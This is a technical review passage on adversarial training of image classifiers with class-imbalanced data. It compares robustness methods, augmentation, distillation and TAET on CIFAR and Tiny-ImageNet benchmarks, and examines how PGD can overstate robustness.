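To resist every attack on its training set, a network must correctly classify every image within 8/255 of each training image. It can do this by learning features that a class such as trucks shares, or by memorising the region around each training image separately, which does not help on test images. Memorising 100 trucks is easy, even with new attacks on them in every epoch, whereas memorising 5,000 aeroplanes takes much of the network's capacity. Balanced softmax may speed up memorisation because it gives images from rare classes larger gradients.

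Cho and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10-LT at an IR of 50 fit this account. The table shows accuracy under 20-step PGD at the best and last epochs for three methods that correct for class frequency.

| Network and method | All classes | Smallest class | Share lost, all classes | Share lost, smallest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, RoBal | 35.33% → 28.04% | 33.1% → 15.9% | 21% | 52% |
| ResNet-18, REAT | 35.98% → 28.67% | 29.1% → 11.6% | 20% | 60% |
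| ResNet-18, AT-BSL | 35.87% → 29.40% | 22.0% → 8.7% | 18% | 60% |
| WideResNet-34-10, RoBal | 32.82% → 24.74% | 22.8% → 5.7% | 25% | 75% |
| WideResNet-34-10, REAT | 33.45% → 25.90% | 20.8% → 3.6% | 23% | 83% |
| WideResNet-34-10, AT-BSL | 35.08% → 26.87% | 18.9% → 4.3% | 23% | 77% |

The larger network loses more, perhaps because it memorises more easily. Robust accuracy on the training images of the smallest class would show memorisation directly, but the table has only test results.

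On CIFAR-100-LT the pattern is weaker. With AT-BSL at imbalance ratios of 5, 10 and 20, the ten smallest classes lost about a quarter of their PGD accuracy, compared with 13% to 16% across all classes. At a ratio of 50 they stayed at about 4%, presumably because they had little robustness to lose.

The simplest remedy for robust overfitting is early stopping, or keeping the weights from the best epoch. But choosing that epoch properly requires held-out images, and a dataset with only 100 truck images cannot spare many of them. The epoch that is best on average may also be a poor one for trucks.

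### The learning rate in RoBal's code

Wu and colleagues reported RoBal's results from the last of 80 epochs and said they had not used early stopping. When Yue and colleagues ran the released code, robust accuracy on the test set hardly changed after epoch 60. This looked odd, because adversarial training clearly overfits on the full CIFAR-10, and less data should make overfitting worse.

The explanation was the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. According to the RoBal paper, it starts at 0.1 and falls by a factor of 10 at epochs 60 and 70. In the code, it falls by a factor of 10 in every epoch after the 60th and by a factor of 100 in every epoch after the 75th. These 20 cuts take it from 0.1 to 10⁻²⁶ by epoch 80. The network therefore stops changing within a few epochs of the first cut. This amounts to accidental early stopping, so the results from epoch 80 are really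 those from shortly after epoch 60.

With the learning-rate schedule stated in the paper, Yue and colleagues saw robust accuracy fall steadily after the first learning-rate cut, as it does on balanced data. In their main comparison, RoBal's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 29.54% at the best epoch to 25.63% at the last.

The discrepancy also affects how to interpret Wu and colleagues' comparison of long-tail methods. The other methods probably ran on the same schedule, in which case they also stopped learning soon after epoch 60. Late overfitting would then be a poor explanation for the weak results of resampling or the modest gain from balanced softmax in that comparison, although a network can also overfit repeated images before epoch 60.

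Overfitting may begin without a cut in the learning rate. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), whose two-stage training method *TAET* addresses this problem, found that the robustness of AT-BSL peaked around epoch 25 of 100, well before their first learning rate cut at epoch 75. Robustness then declined gradually at first and more steeply in the last 25 epochs.

### Augmentation on CIFAR-10-LT

Augmentation makes memorising harder because the network rarely sees the same version of an image twice. Rotating a truck or changing its colours moves the image much further than 8/255 per colour value without changing its label. Yue and colleagues augment each image first and then attack the result. Augmenting after the attack would disrupt the perturbation and make the attack weaker.

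The experiments added data augmentation to AT-BSL and measured accuracy under AutoAttack. The ResNet-18 experiment on CIFAR-10-LT used RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen transformations. All the others used AutoAugment, which applies combinations of transformations found by an automated search.

| Dataset and network | Plain, best epoch | Plain, last epoch | Augmented, best epoch | Augmented, last epoch |
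|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT, ResNet-18 | 31.78% | 26.97% | 34.24% | 33.44% |
| CIFAR-10-LT, WideResNet-34-10 | 32.80% | 26.45% | 37.15% | 35.11% |
| CIFAR-100-LT, ResNet-18 | 15.97% | 14.41% | 18.90% | 18.79% |
| CIFAR-100-LT, WideResNet-34-10 | 18.04% | 15.76% | 21.43% | 19.68% |

In the first row, augmentation reduces the drop between the best and last epochs from 4.81 points to 0.80. It also raises the best result by 2.46 points. This gain surprised Yue and colleagues, who cite three earlier papers on balanced data that concluded that augmentation alone does not improve robustness. Their finding may differ less from earlier work than they suggest, because Li and Spratling argued in 2023 that augmentation alone can improve adversarial training.

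The gain from RandAugment is too large to be due to chance. Over five runs, accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 31.65% without it and 34.12% with it, with standard deviations of about half a percentage point. RandAugment adds almost nothing to the training time (22.43 seconds per epoch instead of 22.37).

The gain depends on the training settings. It was only 1.11 points with a batch size of 64 instead of 128, and 0.97 points with 80 epochs instead of 100. It was between 1.04 and 1.99 points at the other imbalance ratios tested (10, 20 and 100), and between 1.55 and 3.15 points when Yue and colleagues varied the number of PGD steps in training from 1 to 13.

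### Eight versions compared

Other kinds of augmentation gave smaller gains. MixUp blends two images and their labels, Cutout blanks out a square, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another. AugMix blends several altered versions of one image, and TrivialAugment applies one random transformation at a random strength. All figures are for AT-BSL with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-LT at the best epoch.

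| Augmentation | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | Clean minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.89% | 35.27% | 31.78% | 37.11 |
| MixUp | 65.82% | 38.05% | 32.92% | 32.90 |
| Cutout | 65.12% | 36.68% | 33.35% | 31.77 |
| CutMix | 64.54% | 37.86% | 32.83% | 31.71 |
| AugMix | 67.12% | 35.95% | 32.51% | 34.61 |
| TrivialAugment | 67.14% | 37.75% | 32.62% | 34.52 |
| AutoAugment | 71.63% | 37.78% | 33.69% | 37.94 |
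| RandAugment | 70.86% | 37.94% | 34.24% | 36.62 |

MixUp has the highest accuracy under PGD but only the fourth-highest under AutoAttack, so PGD alone would give a misleading ranking. The smaller gains, such as the 0.73 points from AugMix, could be due to chance in a single run. Yue and colleagues also tuned the settings of MixUp, Cutout, CutMix and RandAugment on the same task, which favours those methods slightly. Still, all seven methods beat the baseline, whose result was close to its five-run average.

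The last column shows that Cutout and RandAugment improve robustness in different ways. Cutout lowers clean accuracy by 3.77 points but boundary error by 5.34, so the network classifies fewer clean images correctly, but more of those remain correct under attack. RandAugment raises clean accuracy by 1.97 points and lowers boundary error by only 0.49, so most of its robustness gain on this dataset comes from classifying more clean images correctly.

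### Is diversity the reason?

Yue and colleagues propose that augmentation works by making the training examples more diverse, so the network learns richer features. They tested this by changing the set of 14 transformations that RandAugment draws from. The set includes geometric changes, such as rotating and shearing, and changes to brightness and colour.

Among transformations tested one at a time, only Contrast improved robustness over AT-BSL without augmentation. Three others clearly harmed it: Solarize (which inverts bright pixels), AutoContrast (which stretches the brightness range), and Equalize (which evens out the brightness distribution). In trials with random sets of 2 to 14 transformations, each repeated five times, robustness rose with the size of the set.

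Finally, they removed the three harmful transformations from the full set and added them back in every combination:

| Transformations available | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| No augmentation | 31.78% |
| The other 11 | 32.12% |
| 11 and one of the three | 32.51% to 32.76% |
| 11 and two of the three | 33.02% to 33.49% |
| All 14 | 34.24% |

The 11 transformations that seemed less harmful on their own together add only 0.34 points, and the three harmful ones add another 2.12. This is good evidence against choosing augmentations by testing each one separately. The result is also consistent with the diversity explanation, but other explanations fit it too.

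An alternative explanation is how often each transformation is applied, rather than how diverse the set is. When Solarize is the only transformation available, RandAugment applies it to every training image, so the network trains on strangely coloured photographs but is tested on ordinary ones. With 14 transformations available, each draw has only a one in 14 chance of picking Solarize. Solarize could therefore be harmful in large amounts but useful in small ones, even if diversity had no effect. Applying Solarize alone to a small share of the images, and leaving the rest unaltered, would help to separate the two explanations.

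Larger random sets are also more likely to include any particular useful transformation. Contrast, the only transformation that helped on its own, appears in one in seven random pairs but in half of random sets of seven. Contrast can't be the full explanation, because the set of 11 includes it and gains very little. But some combination of transformations might matter more than their number.

Comparisons with other augmentations are also evidence against a simple link between variety and robustness. TrivialAugment draws from a similar set of transformations at random strengths, but gained only 0.84 points. IDBH, Li and Spratling's augmentation, is explicitly designed for diversity and a suitable level of difficulty, but with AT-BSL it reached 31.24%, slightly below AT-BSL without augmentation. CUDA, which was designed for long-tailed data and adjusts the strength of augmentation for each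 class, reached 31.49%.

Augmentation may instead help mainly by delaying overfitting, so the network can keep learning general features for longer. Training for 100 epochs rather than 80 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 32.92% to 34.24% with RandAugment but made little difference without it. Yue and colleagues attribute this to diversity, since more varied examples take longer to learn, but delaying overfitting would have the same effect.

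### Results with other training methods

If augmentation improved robustness by itself, it should help most forms of adversarial training. Yue and colleagues tested it with nine methods on two datasets and two networks, and report that it helps "with few exceptions". It raised AutoAttack accuracy in 28 of the 36 cases, but five of the eight exceptions come from ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-LT, the setting in which they developed the diversity explanation. There, RandAugment raised the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training only from 25.76% to 25.90% and lowered its clean accuracy from 49.35% to 44.31%. It slightly lowered the robust accuracy of REAT, from 32.20% to 31.84%, although REAT also uses balanced softmax.

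With the WideResNet on the same dataset, AutoAugment raised standard adversarial training from 27.07% to 31.64%, a larger gain than for AT-BSL. A larger network has more capacity to memorise and may also need more varied images to make use of its size. MART, AWP and LAS-AT all overfit little. On CIFAR-10-LT, augmentation made MART and AWP worse with both networks, as would be expected if it mainly prevented memorising, but LAS-AT, which learns how to set its own training attack, gained 3.70 points with the WideResNet.

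Augmentation also makes some published comparisons uneven. In the RobustLT experiments, Zhang and colleagues used AT-BSL with AutoAugment for the WideResNet and RandAugment for the ResNet-18, according to a footnote. The high AT-BSL baseline therefore reflects augmentation as well as the loss, and RobustLT improves on the two combined.

### Rare classes on CIFAR-100-LT

In per-class plots by Yue and colleagues, augmentation improved almost every class of CIFAR-10-LT, with larger gains in the five smallest. Cho and colleagues give exact figures for the tail in a 2025 retest on CIFAR-100-LT, using a ResNet-18 and an IR of 10. Their plain versions already included random crops and flips. PGD accuracy is for the ten smallest classes.

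| Method | AutoAttack, best epoch | Tail PGD, best epoch | AutoAttack, last epoch | Tail PGD, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-BSL | 15.73% | 12.4% | 14.07% | 9.1% |
| AT-BSL, RandAugment | 18.58% | 16.8% | 17.42% | 14.6% |
| AT-BSL, AutoAugment | 18.66% | 16.4% | 18.45% | 16.3% |
| RoBal | 16.78% | 8.0% | 14.73% | 6.7% |
| RoBal, RandAugment | 17.02% | 7.7% | 16.05% | 7.4% |
| RoBal, AutoAugment | 17.05% | 6.7% | 16.30% | 7.4% |

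Adding AutoAugment to AT-BSL raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.93 points at the best epoch, which exactly replicates the gain that Yue and colleagues measured with the same dataset and type of network. With AutoAugment, the tail classes lose almost no accuracy between the best and last epochs.

RandAugment raises PGD accuracy on the tail classes by 4.4 points but clean accuracy by only 1.6, from 33.1% to 34.7%, so on these classes it mainly protects images that the network could already recognise. The gap in PGD accuracy between the tail and the average barely narrows, because PGD accuracy over all classes also rises, by 4.1 points.

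Augmentation does not improve RoBal's performance on tail classes at the best epoch. In these runs, RoBal correctly classified only 18.4% of clean tail images, compared with 33.1% for AT-BSL, so it probably still had a strong bias towards frequent classes. Augmentation alters the images in every class without adding any, so class frequencies stay the same. It therefore seems to work best after another method has corrected the bias.

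### Generated images

A generative model can add new images instead of altering old ones. For CIFAR-10-LT at an IR of 50, Yue and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into images, and used it to generate 100,000 images per class. They set the share of generated data in training to 70%. AT-BSL with a ResNet-18 then reached 72.61% clean accuracy and 39.48% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack result is 7.70 points higher than with AT-BSL alone and 5.24 points higher than with RandAugment.

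It is higher than the 37.75% that Li and colleagues obtained by training on a small balanced set of real images, a result they treated as an upper limit for methods that correct imbalance. Training with generated images can exceed that limit because it also increases the total amount of training data.

The improvement could come from at least two sources, because the generated images add variety and even out the class sizes. In a mixture of 70% generated and 30% original images, aeroplanes make up about 18% and trucks about 7%, so the ratio between them falls from 50 to about 2.5. Balanced softmax would over-correct if it still used the original class sizes, and Yue and colleagues do not say which sizes they used. A control that generated images in the original long-tailed proportions would separate the effect of variety from that of class balance. Adding equal numbers of generated images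 to every class would not separate them, even in small amounts that left most of the imbalance in place.

It is also unclear how much variety the generated images add to the rare classes. If the diffusion model was trained only on the long-tailed set, it produced 100,000 truck images from 100 photographs. *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025) found that a standard diffusion model's images of a tail class mostly cluster around the training images. Truck images like these would do little to prevent memorisation. Yue and colleagues report only averages for this experiment, so much of the gain may come from the larger classes, for which the diffusion model had far more training photographs.

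## Balanced teachers and two-stage training

Augmentation slows the memorisation of rare images, but the network still trains on a skewed dataset throughout. Two methods from 2025 address this. Cho and colleagues train a separate network on balanced data, then use it to guide the main one. TAET, proposed by Wang and colleagues, starts with clean images and later introduces attacks, together with a loss that balances the classes.

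### Learning from a teacher

In knowledge distillation, one network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained network (the teacher), usually while also learning the correct labels. For a photograph labelled "truck", the teacher might output probabilities of 70% for "truck", 25% for "car" and 5% for "ship". The student therefore also learns which other classes the image resembles, which the label alone doesn't show.

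Most work on robust distillation uses a large teacher to improve a small student. Cho and colleagues use the same architecture for both and call their method self-distillation, although the teacher is a separate network. The teacher is useful because it is trained on classes of equal size. In their two-class model, adversarial training disadvantages the tail class only when the classes differ in size, so this teacher should not have that bias.

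The method has two steps:

```
teacher f_B:   draw γ · n_min images from every class
               train on PGD attacks with ordinary cross-entropy
               30 epochs, batches of 32

student f:     start from new random weights and use all the long-tailed data
               x' = PGD attack on x against the student
               loss = balanced softmax(f(x'), y) + α · KD(f(x'), f_B(x))
               100 epochs, batches of 128
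```

Here n_min is the size of the smallest class, and KD measures the difference between the student's prediction for the attacked image and the teacher's prediction for the clean one. The KD term therefore works like the penalty in TRADES, except that the target is the teacher's clean prediction instead of the student's own.

### The size of the balanced set

Cho and colleagues set γ to half the imbalance ratio (IR), which gives every class half as many images as the largest class originally had. For CIFAR-10-LT at an IR of 50, γ is 25 and the smallest class has 100 images, so each class gets 2,500:

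| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 5,000 | 3,237 | 2,096 | 1,357 | 879 | 569 | 368 | 239 | 154 | 100 |
| Balanced set | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Average copies per image | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 16.2 | 25 |

The paper calls this a "sub-dataset", but its 25,000 images outnumber the 14,000 in the original. At most about 10,800 of them are different photographs. The teacher loses half of the aeroplanes and almost a quarter of the cars, and sees each truck 25 times per epoch. (Zhang and colleagues describe the sampling the wrong way round, with more copies of head images and fewer tail images.)

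### Why the weakest teacher works best

To find out what makes a good teacher, Cho and colleagues compared four on CIFAR-100-LT at an IR of 10. Three had trained for 100 epochs on the full long-tailed set, one each with RoBal, REAT and AT-BSL, and the fourth was the balanced teacher. The tail here is the ten smallest classes.

| Teacher | Clean, all | PGD, all | Clean, tail | PGD, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
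| RoBal | 44.27% | 19.67% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| REAT | 45.73% | 18.22% | 32.2% | 11.4% |
| AT-BSL | 45.38% | 18.04% | 33.1% | 12.4% |
| Balanced teacher | 35.71% | 14.94% | 34.6% | 14.1% |

The balanced teacher had the lowest overall accuracy and the highest tail accuracy, and it produced the best student. That student reached 46.13% clean accuracy and 22.42% accuracy under PGD overall, and 17.9% under PGD on the tail, all higher than its teacher's results.

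A student can outperform its teacher because it also learns from the labels and from head images that the teacher never saw. The balanced teacher's low average comes mainly from the larger classes, for which the student has plenty of images. The teacher's PGD accuracy is nearly even, at 14.1% on the tail and 15.0% on the other ninety classes, compared with 12.4% and 18.7% for AT-BSL. Cho and colleagues conclude that a teacher's balance matters more than its average accuracy.

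The comparison does not quite prove this. The teacher's predictions enter the loss only for clean images, so its robust accuracy has no direct effect on the student. On clean tail images, the balanced teacher is just 1.5 points better than AT-BSL. It also trained for 30 epochs instead of 100, so it has probably memorised fewer of its training images. Its predictions on those images would then be less certain and contain more information beyond the label. Testing an AT-BSL teacher stopped after 30 epochs would show whether balance or shorter training matters more.

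### Gains over balanced softmax

The next table compares AT-BSL with the student. The tail is the smallest class in CIFAR-10-LT, the ten smallest in CIFAR-100-LT, and the twenty smallest in Tiny-ImageNet-LT.

| Dataset and network | AutoAttack, all, best epoch | PGD, tail, best epoch | PGD, tail, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT, ResNet-18 | 32.27% → 34.32% | 22.0% → 36.9% | 8.7% → 36.2% |
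| CIFAR-10-LT, WideResNet-34-10 | 32.26% → 35.97% | 18.9% → 33.7% | 4.3% → 12.7% |
| CIFAR-100-LT, ResNet-18 | 15.73% → 18.73% | 12.4% → 17.9% | 9.1% → 17.6% |
| CIFAR-100-LT, WideResNet-34-10 | 17.10% → 20.16% | 13.3% → 19.5% | 9.5% → 18.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet-LT, PreActResNet-18 | 11.85% → 12.57% | 13.0% → 16.0% | 7.0% → 12.6% |

The first row has the largest tail gain at the best epoch. The balanced teacher narrows the gap in PGD accuracy between trucks and the other nine classes from 15.4 points to 2.2. Trucks account for half of the improvement in overall PGD accuracy. The tail results use only PGD. The student's overall gain is smaller under AutoAttack (2.05 points) than under PGD (2.98), so the 14.9-point gain on trucks might also shrink under a stronger attack.

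Distillation also prevents most of the late decline in robustness on ResNet-18. It is much less effective on the WideResNet with CIFAR-10-LT, where the student's PGD accuracy on trucks falls from 33.7% to 12.7% by the last epoch. The larger network may learn the labels of the 100 truck images so thoroughly that matching the teacher no longer prevents this decline.

The paper's abstract claims a gain of 20.3 points on the CIFAR-10-LT tail class. That gain is measured at the last epoch against RoBal, the best earlier method on that class. At the best epochs, the student leads RoBal by only 3.8 points (36.9% against 33.1%), although PGD probably overestimates RoBal's robustness because RoBal uses a cosine classifier.

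Neither chance nor longer training explains the improvement on CIFAR-100-LT. The student's tail PGD accuracy averaged 17.84% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. Training AT-BSL for 200 epochs instead of 100 lowered its best tail result from 12.4% to 9.7%.

The strength of the distillation term matters more than the size of the balanced set. With γ at half the imbalance ratio, tail PGD accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT rose from 11.4% at the smallest α tested to 18.0% at the largest, with a slight loss of overall clean accuracy. At the largest α, tail accuracy was still 14.9% with a teacher trained at γ = 1, which uses only 50 images per class and repeats none, so repetition is not essential to the method. These figures appear to come from the last epoch, where AT-BSL scored 9.1%.

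### The limit at ten images

Cho and colleagues also varied the imbalance ratio of CIFAR-100-LT. The results are for a ResNet-18 at the best epoch.

| Imbalance ratio | Images in the smallest class | PGD, tail: AT-BSL | PGD, tail: student | AutoAttack, all: AT-BSL | AutoAttack, all: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 18.2% | 20.9% | 18.65% | 20.10% |
| 10 | 50 | 12.4% | 17.9% | 15.73% | 18.73% |
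| 20 | 25 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 13.62% | 16.36% |
| 50 | 10 | 4.2% | 5.2% | 10.91% | 13.58% |

At an IR of 50, the student reaches only 5.2% on the tail, a gain of ten correctly classified test images out of 1,000. The teacher's set contains 25 copies of each image from the smallest class, as in CIFAR-10-LT at the same ratio, but here that class has only ten distinct images instead of 100. Balancing the set corrects the bias, yet ten images still provide too little variety to learn from.

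The overall gain at this ratio is still 2.67 points, so most of it must come from larger classes. Even at an IR of 10, PGD accuracy rises by 4.3 points on the other ninety classes, not much less than the 5.5-point rise on the tail. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from distillation in general, which would also help a network trained on balanced data.

### TAET's two stages

In Two-Stage Adversarial Equalization Training (TAET), Wang and colleagues train on clean images with ordinary cross-entropy for the first 40 of 100 epochs. They then switch to ten-step PGD attacks and a new loss for the remaining 60. The learning rate stays at 0.1 through the switch and first falls at epoch 75.

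They start without attacks because cross-entropy on clean images converges quickly and provides stable gradients. They also argue that low clean accuracy may limit robustness, so raising it early should help robustness later. Finally, they expect the later switch to adversarial training to reduce robust overfitting and save computation.

At the end of the first stage, accuracy under PGD is close to zero. It climbs rapidly after the switch to the new loss, and late in training it exceeds the accuracy of a network that used that loss from the start. The second stage has to change the features as well as the final layer, because features learned without attacks offer almost no protection. In staged training without attacks, Terven and colleagues could leave the features unchanged in the second stage.

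### The equalisation loss

Wang and colleagues compute the average loss L_c of each class on attacked images and combine three terms, each with a weight of 0.1:

```
balanced cross-class loss    BCL  = (1/C) · Σ_c L_c
hierarchical deviation loss  HDL  = (1/C) · Σ_c (L_c − L̄)²
rare class emphasis loss     RCEL = Σ_c ( L_c / Σ_j L_j )²
```

BCL gives every class the same influence, whatever its size, so it works like inverse-frequency weighting. HDL is the variance of the class losses and penalises differences between them. RCEL is meant to emphasise rare classes, but class size does not appear in it. Writing V for the variance and L̄ for the mean of the class losses, the three terms simplify to

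```
BCL = L̄        HDL = V        RCEL = 1/C + V / (C · L̄²)
```

RCEL therefore penalises the same variance as HDL, relative to the squared mean. With ten classes, it has much less influence than HDL unless the mean loss is small.

HDL can have the side effect of giving a class a negative weight, so that the update increases that class's loss. Together, BCL and HDL give each class an effective weight proportional to 1 + 2(L_c − L̄). If the mean loss is 1.5, a class with a loss of 2.2 has a weight of 2.4, but one with a loss of 0.8 has a weight of −0.4. Taken literally, the formula gives a negative weight to any class whose loss is more than about 0.5 below the mean.

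The tuning results fit this concern. Wang and colleagues tried weights of 0.05 and 0.1 for each term, and accuracy under PGD ranged from 31.24% to 35.15%. The two lowest results came from settings that gave HDL twice the weight of BCL, which makes negative weights more common. With equal weights, 0.05 and 0.1 gave almost the same accuracy (35.04% and 35.15%).

### TAET's results and ablations

Wang and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-LT and averaged accuracy over the classes, which they call balanced accuracy or, under attack, balanced robustness.

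| Imbalance ratio | Clean: AT-BSL | Clean: TAET | AutoAttack: AT-BSL | AutoAttack: TAET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72.74% | 74.67% | 25.26% | 30.57% |
| 20 | 66.40% | 66.93% | 21.46% | 27.84% |
| 50 | 58.23% | 59.37% | 19.79% | 25.30% |
| 100 | 54.73% | 52.68% | 18.29% | 22.98% |

TAET gains between 4.7 and 6.4 points under AutoAttack. At an imbalance ratio of 10, PGD accuracy rose from 21.7% to 36.34% on ships and from 19% to 27% on trucks, but only from 23.02% to 23.74% on dogs. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 100 trucks, so the gain on trucks would be eight images.

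All these results come from the last epoch, and the paper does not compare the methods at their best epochs. AT-BSL's robustness had been falling for most of training by the last epoch, so much of TAET's lead could come from overfitting less. TAET trains on adversarial examples for only 60 epochs, which may explain part of the difference.

In an ablation, the 40 clean epochs raised clean accuracy by 7.19 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 1.04. If this used the same settings as the main comparison, the equalisation loss alone would reach about 67.5% clean accuracy, below AT-BSL, and 29.5% under AutoAttack. The second stage would then account for most of the robustness gain, while the clean epochs would recover clean accuracy. Among the three loss terms, BCL contributed most to accuracy, and HDL and RCEL worked best together. The experiments lack a control that runs AT-BSL after 40 clean epochs,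 which would show whether the equalisation loss is better than balanced softmax after the same start.

TAET has only a small advantage on DermaMNIST, a set of about 10,000 skin-lesion images in seven classes with an imbalance ratio of 58.66. It scored 21.74% under AutoAttack, compared with 21.04% for AT-BSL. When a ViT-B/16 vision transformer was trained from scratch on CIFAR-10-LT, AT-BSL stayed at the 10% expected from guessing, while TAET reached 22.65% clean accuracy and 14.72% under AutoAttack. TAET's clean epochs may therefore help when adversarial training alone doesn't raise accuracy above chance.

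Zhao and colleagues retested TAET in 2026 with a ResNet, using balanced test sets. They count the smallest 80% of classes as the tail and report accuracy under 20-step PGD:

| Dataset | All: balanced softmax | All: TAET | Tail: balanced softmax | Tail: TAET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT, IR 50 | 31.98% | 33.32% | 22.75% | 26.12% |
| CIFAR-100-LT, IR 10 | 18.10% | 17.36% | 17.10% | 15.94% |
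| Tiny-ImageNet-LT, IR 10 | 13.08% | 12.04% | 11.41% | 10.29% |

TAET helps on CIFAR-10-LT, though it lowers clean accuracy there by 4.6 points, and it hurts on the other two datasets. The pattern was the same with a WideResNet. Wang and colleagues had reported that TAET raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100-LT from 18.71% to 22.25%, but they used ordinary accuracy, which in their tests gives more weight to frequent classes.

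The number of classes could explain the weaker results. If TAET computes class losses one batch at a time, a batch of 128 images from CIFAR-100-LT contains an average of 1.3 images per class and about 0.3 from the smallest class. A class's loss then depends on one image or none, and HDL responds mostly to noise.

### What the methods assume about rare classes

The balanced teacher selects classes for extra help by their size. This misses classes that are hard for other reasons, such as cats, and it relies on the few tail images being varied enough to learn from. TAET instead targets classes with a high training loss, so it can help a weak class of any size. But like CGRm, it measures weakness on training images, so it can miss a rare class whose training images the network has memorised.

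### Training cost

The two methods differ greatly in how much computation they require. On CIFAR-10-LT at an IR of 50, 100 epochs of AT-BSL require attacks on 1.4 million images, counting repeats. Training the balanced teacher adds 30 epochs of 25,000 images, or 750,000 more attacks, raising the total by about 54%. On CIFAR-100-LT at an IR of 10, the increase is about 38%. The student also needs one teacher prediction for each clean image, which takes little computation compared with a ten-step attack, and the teacher's weights must stay in memory.

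TAET reduces computation because 40 of its 100 epochs have no attacks. Wang and colleagues calculate a saving of 39.2%, but their formula divides the computation for the clean epochs twice by that for an adversarial epoch. By their estimates, a clean epoch takes 13.9% as much computation as an adversarial one, so the saving is 0.4 × 86.1%, or 34.4%. The whole balanced-teacher procedure would therefore take more than twice as much computation as TAET.

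They also claim that the clean stage uses 1,629 MB less memory. Their formula multiplies 128 images by 3 colour channels, 32 × 32 pixels and 4 bytes, which gives about 1.6 MB, a thousandth of the claimed saving. Attacks may need memory that the formula leaves out. Any saving ends at epoch 40, though, and the graphics card must still have enough memory for the adversarial stage.

Data augmentation takes less compute than training a teacher and gives much of the same improvement. On CIFAR-100-LT, AT-BSL with AutoAugment came within 0.1 points of the unaugmented student under AutoAttack, and within 1.5 points on tail classes under PGD. Adding AutoAugment to the student raised its accuracy under AutoAttack to 20.08% but barely changed its accuracy on tail classes.

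## How far the reported gains can be compared

Papers that propose new methods for long-tailed adversarial training usually claim a gain of a few points of robust accuracy over the previous best. Differences in the test attack, the definition of the tail, the training settings or the choice of epoch can also produce a gap of that size.

### How PGD can overstate robustness

PGD pushes an image hardest towards the likeliest wrong class, as the gradient given by Wu and colleagues shows:

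```
Σ over i ≠ y of  p_i · (W_i − W_y)
```

Here p_i is the predicted probability of class i, W_i is its weight vector and y is the correct class.

The probabilities depend on the scale of the logits, but the prediction does not. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number leaves the largest one largest, so clean accuracy and true robustness stay the same while the attack changes. Suppose an image has a logit of 2 for the correct class, and 1 and 0 for classes A and B:

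| Logits multiplied by | Probability, correct class | Probability, class A | Probability, class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | about 10⁻¹⁷⁴ |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.337 | 0.333 | 0.330 |

When the logits are very large, the gradient becomes very small. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient does no harm unless it is rounded to zero. But networks usually compute in single precision, which rounds a value as small as 10⁻⁸⁷ to zero, and PGD cannot change the image when the gradient is zero. This affects only correctly classified images, because the network gives a wrong class a high probability when it misclassifies an image. This is why the share of zero gradients levelled off at the network's clean accuracy when Wu and colleagues scaled up the logits.

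When the logits are very small, all classes have nearly the same probability. The gradient then points from W_y towards the average of all the weight vectors, so the attack no longer targets the closest wrong class. Wu and colleagues conclude that the attack degenerates into a single step. This is a slight exaggeration, because the pixel changes that move the features in a given direction still vary as the image changes.

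Wu and colleagues confirmed both effects by rescaling a trained network's final layer. Accuracy under AutoAttack stayed the same at every scale because AutoAttack includes an attack whose loss is a ratio of logit differences, so the scale cancels out. Accuracy under PGD was lowest near the original scale and rose when the scale was either increased or decreased.

### A false gain of ten points

A correction for class frequency can unintentionally change the scale of the logits. The next table shows three corrections that Wu and colleagues applied to a trained WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10-LT at an IR of 50.

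| Correction after training | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.33% | 29.30% | 28.15% |
| Divide W_i by n_i^0.3 | 73.84% | 39.05% | 28.23% |
| Divide W_i by its squared length | 72.70% | 36.57% | 29.77% |
| Subtract log n_i from the logit | 74.25% | 31.95% | 30.45% |

Dividing by n_i^0.3 gives the highest PGD accuracy of the 16 entries in the comparison but ranks 11th under AutoAttack. It improves accuracy over the uncorrected network by 9.75 points under PGD and 0.08 points under AutoAttack.

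This may be because the formula shrinks every logit, which weakens the PGD attack. It divides the logit for aeroplanes (5,000 training images) by 12.9 and the logit for trucks (100 images) by 4.0. Only the ratio between these divisors is needed to correct the bias. Using n_i/n_max in place of n_i would give exactly the same predictions with logits 12.9 times as large, and PGD accuracy would probably be much lower.

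Cosine classifiers have a similar problem. Yue and colleagues attribute it to normalisation, which makes the gradient much smaller, but gradient size alone should not affect an attack that uses only the gradient's sign. The averaging effect is a more likely cause. RoBal's logits lie between −10 and 10, and when the REAT paper multiplied them by 10, PGD became stronger. If the logits had already been too large, this would have made PGD weaker.

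The overstatement varies a lot between methods. These are the best-epoch results of Yue and colleagues for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-LT at an IR of 50. The CW attack compares logits directly, without a softmax, and GAIRAT is a method for balanced data that weights training images individually.

| Method | 20-step PGD | CW | AutoAttack | PGD minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 27.30% | 26.93% | 25.76% | 1.54 |
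| GAIRAT | 27.46% | 21.65% | 20.41% | 7.05 |
| RoBal | 35.93% | 31.05% | 29.54% | 6.39 |
| REAT | 35.83% | 33.88% | 32.20% | 3.63 |
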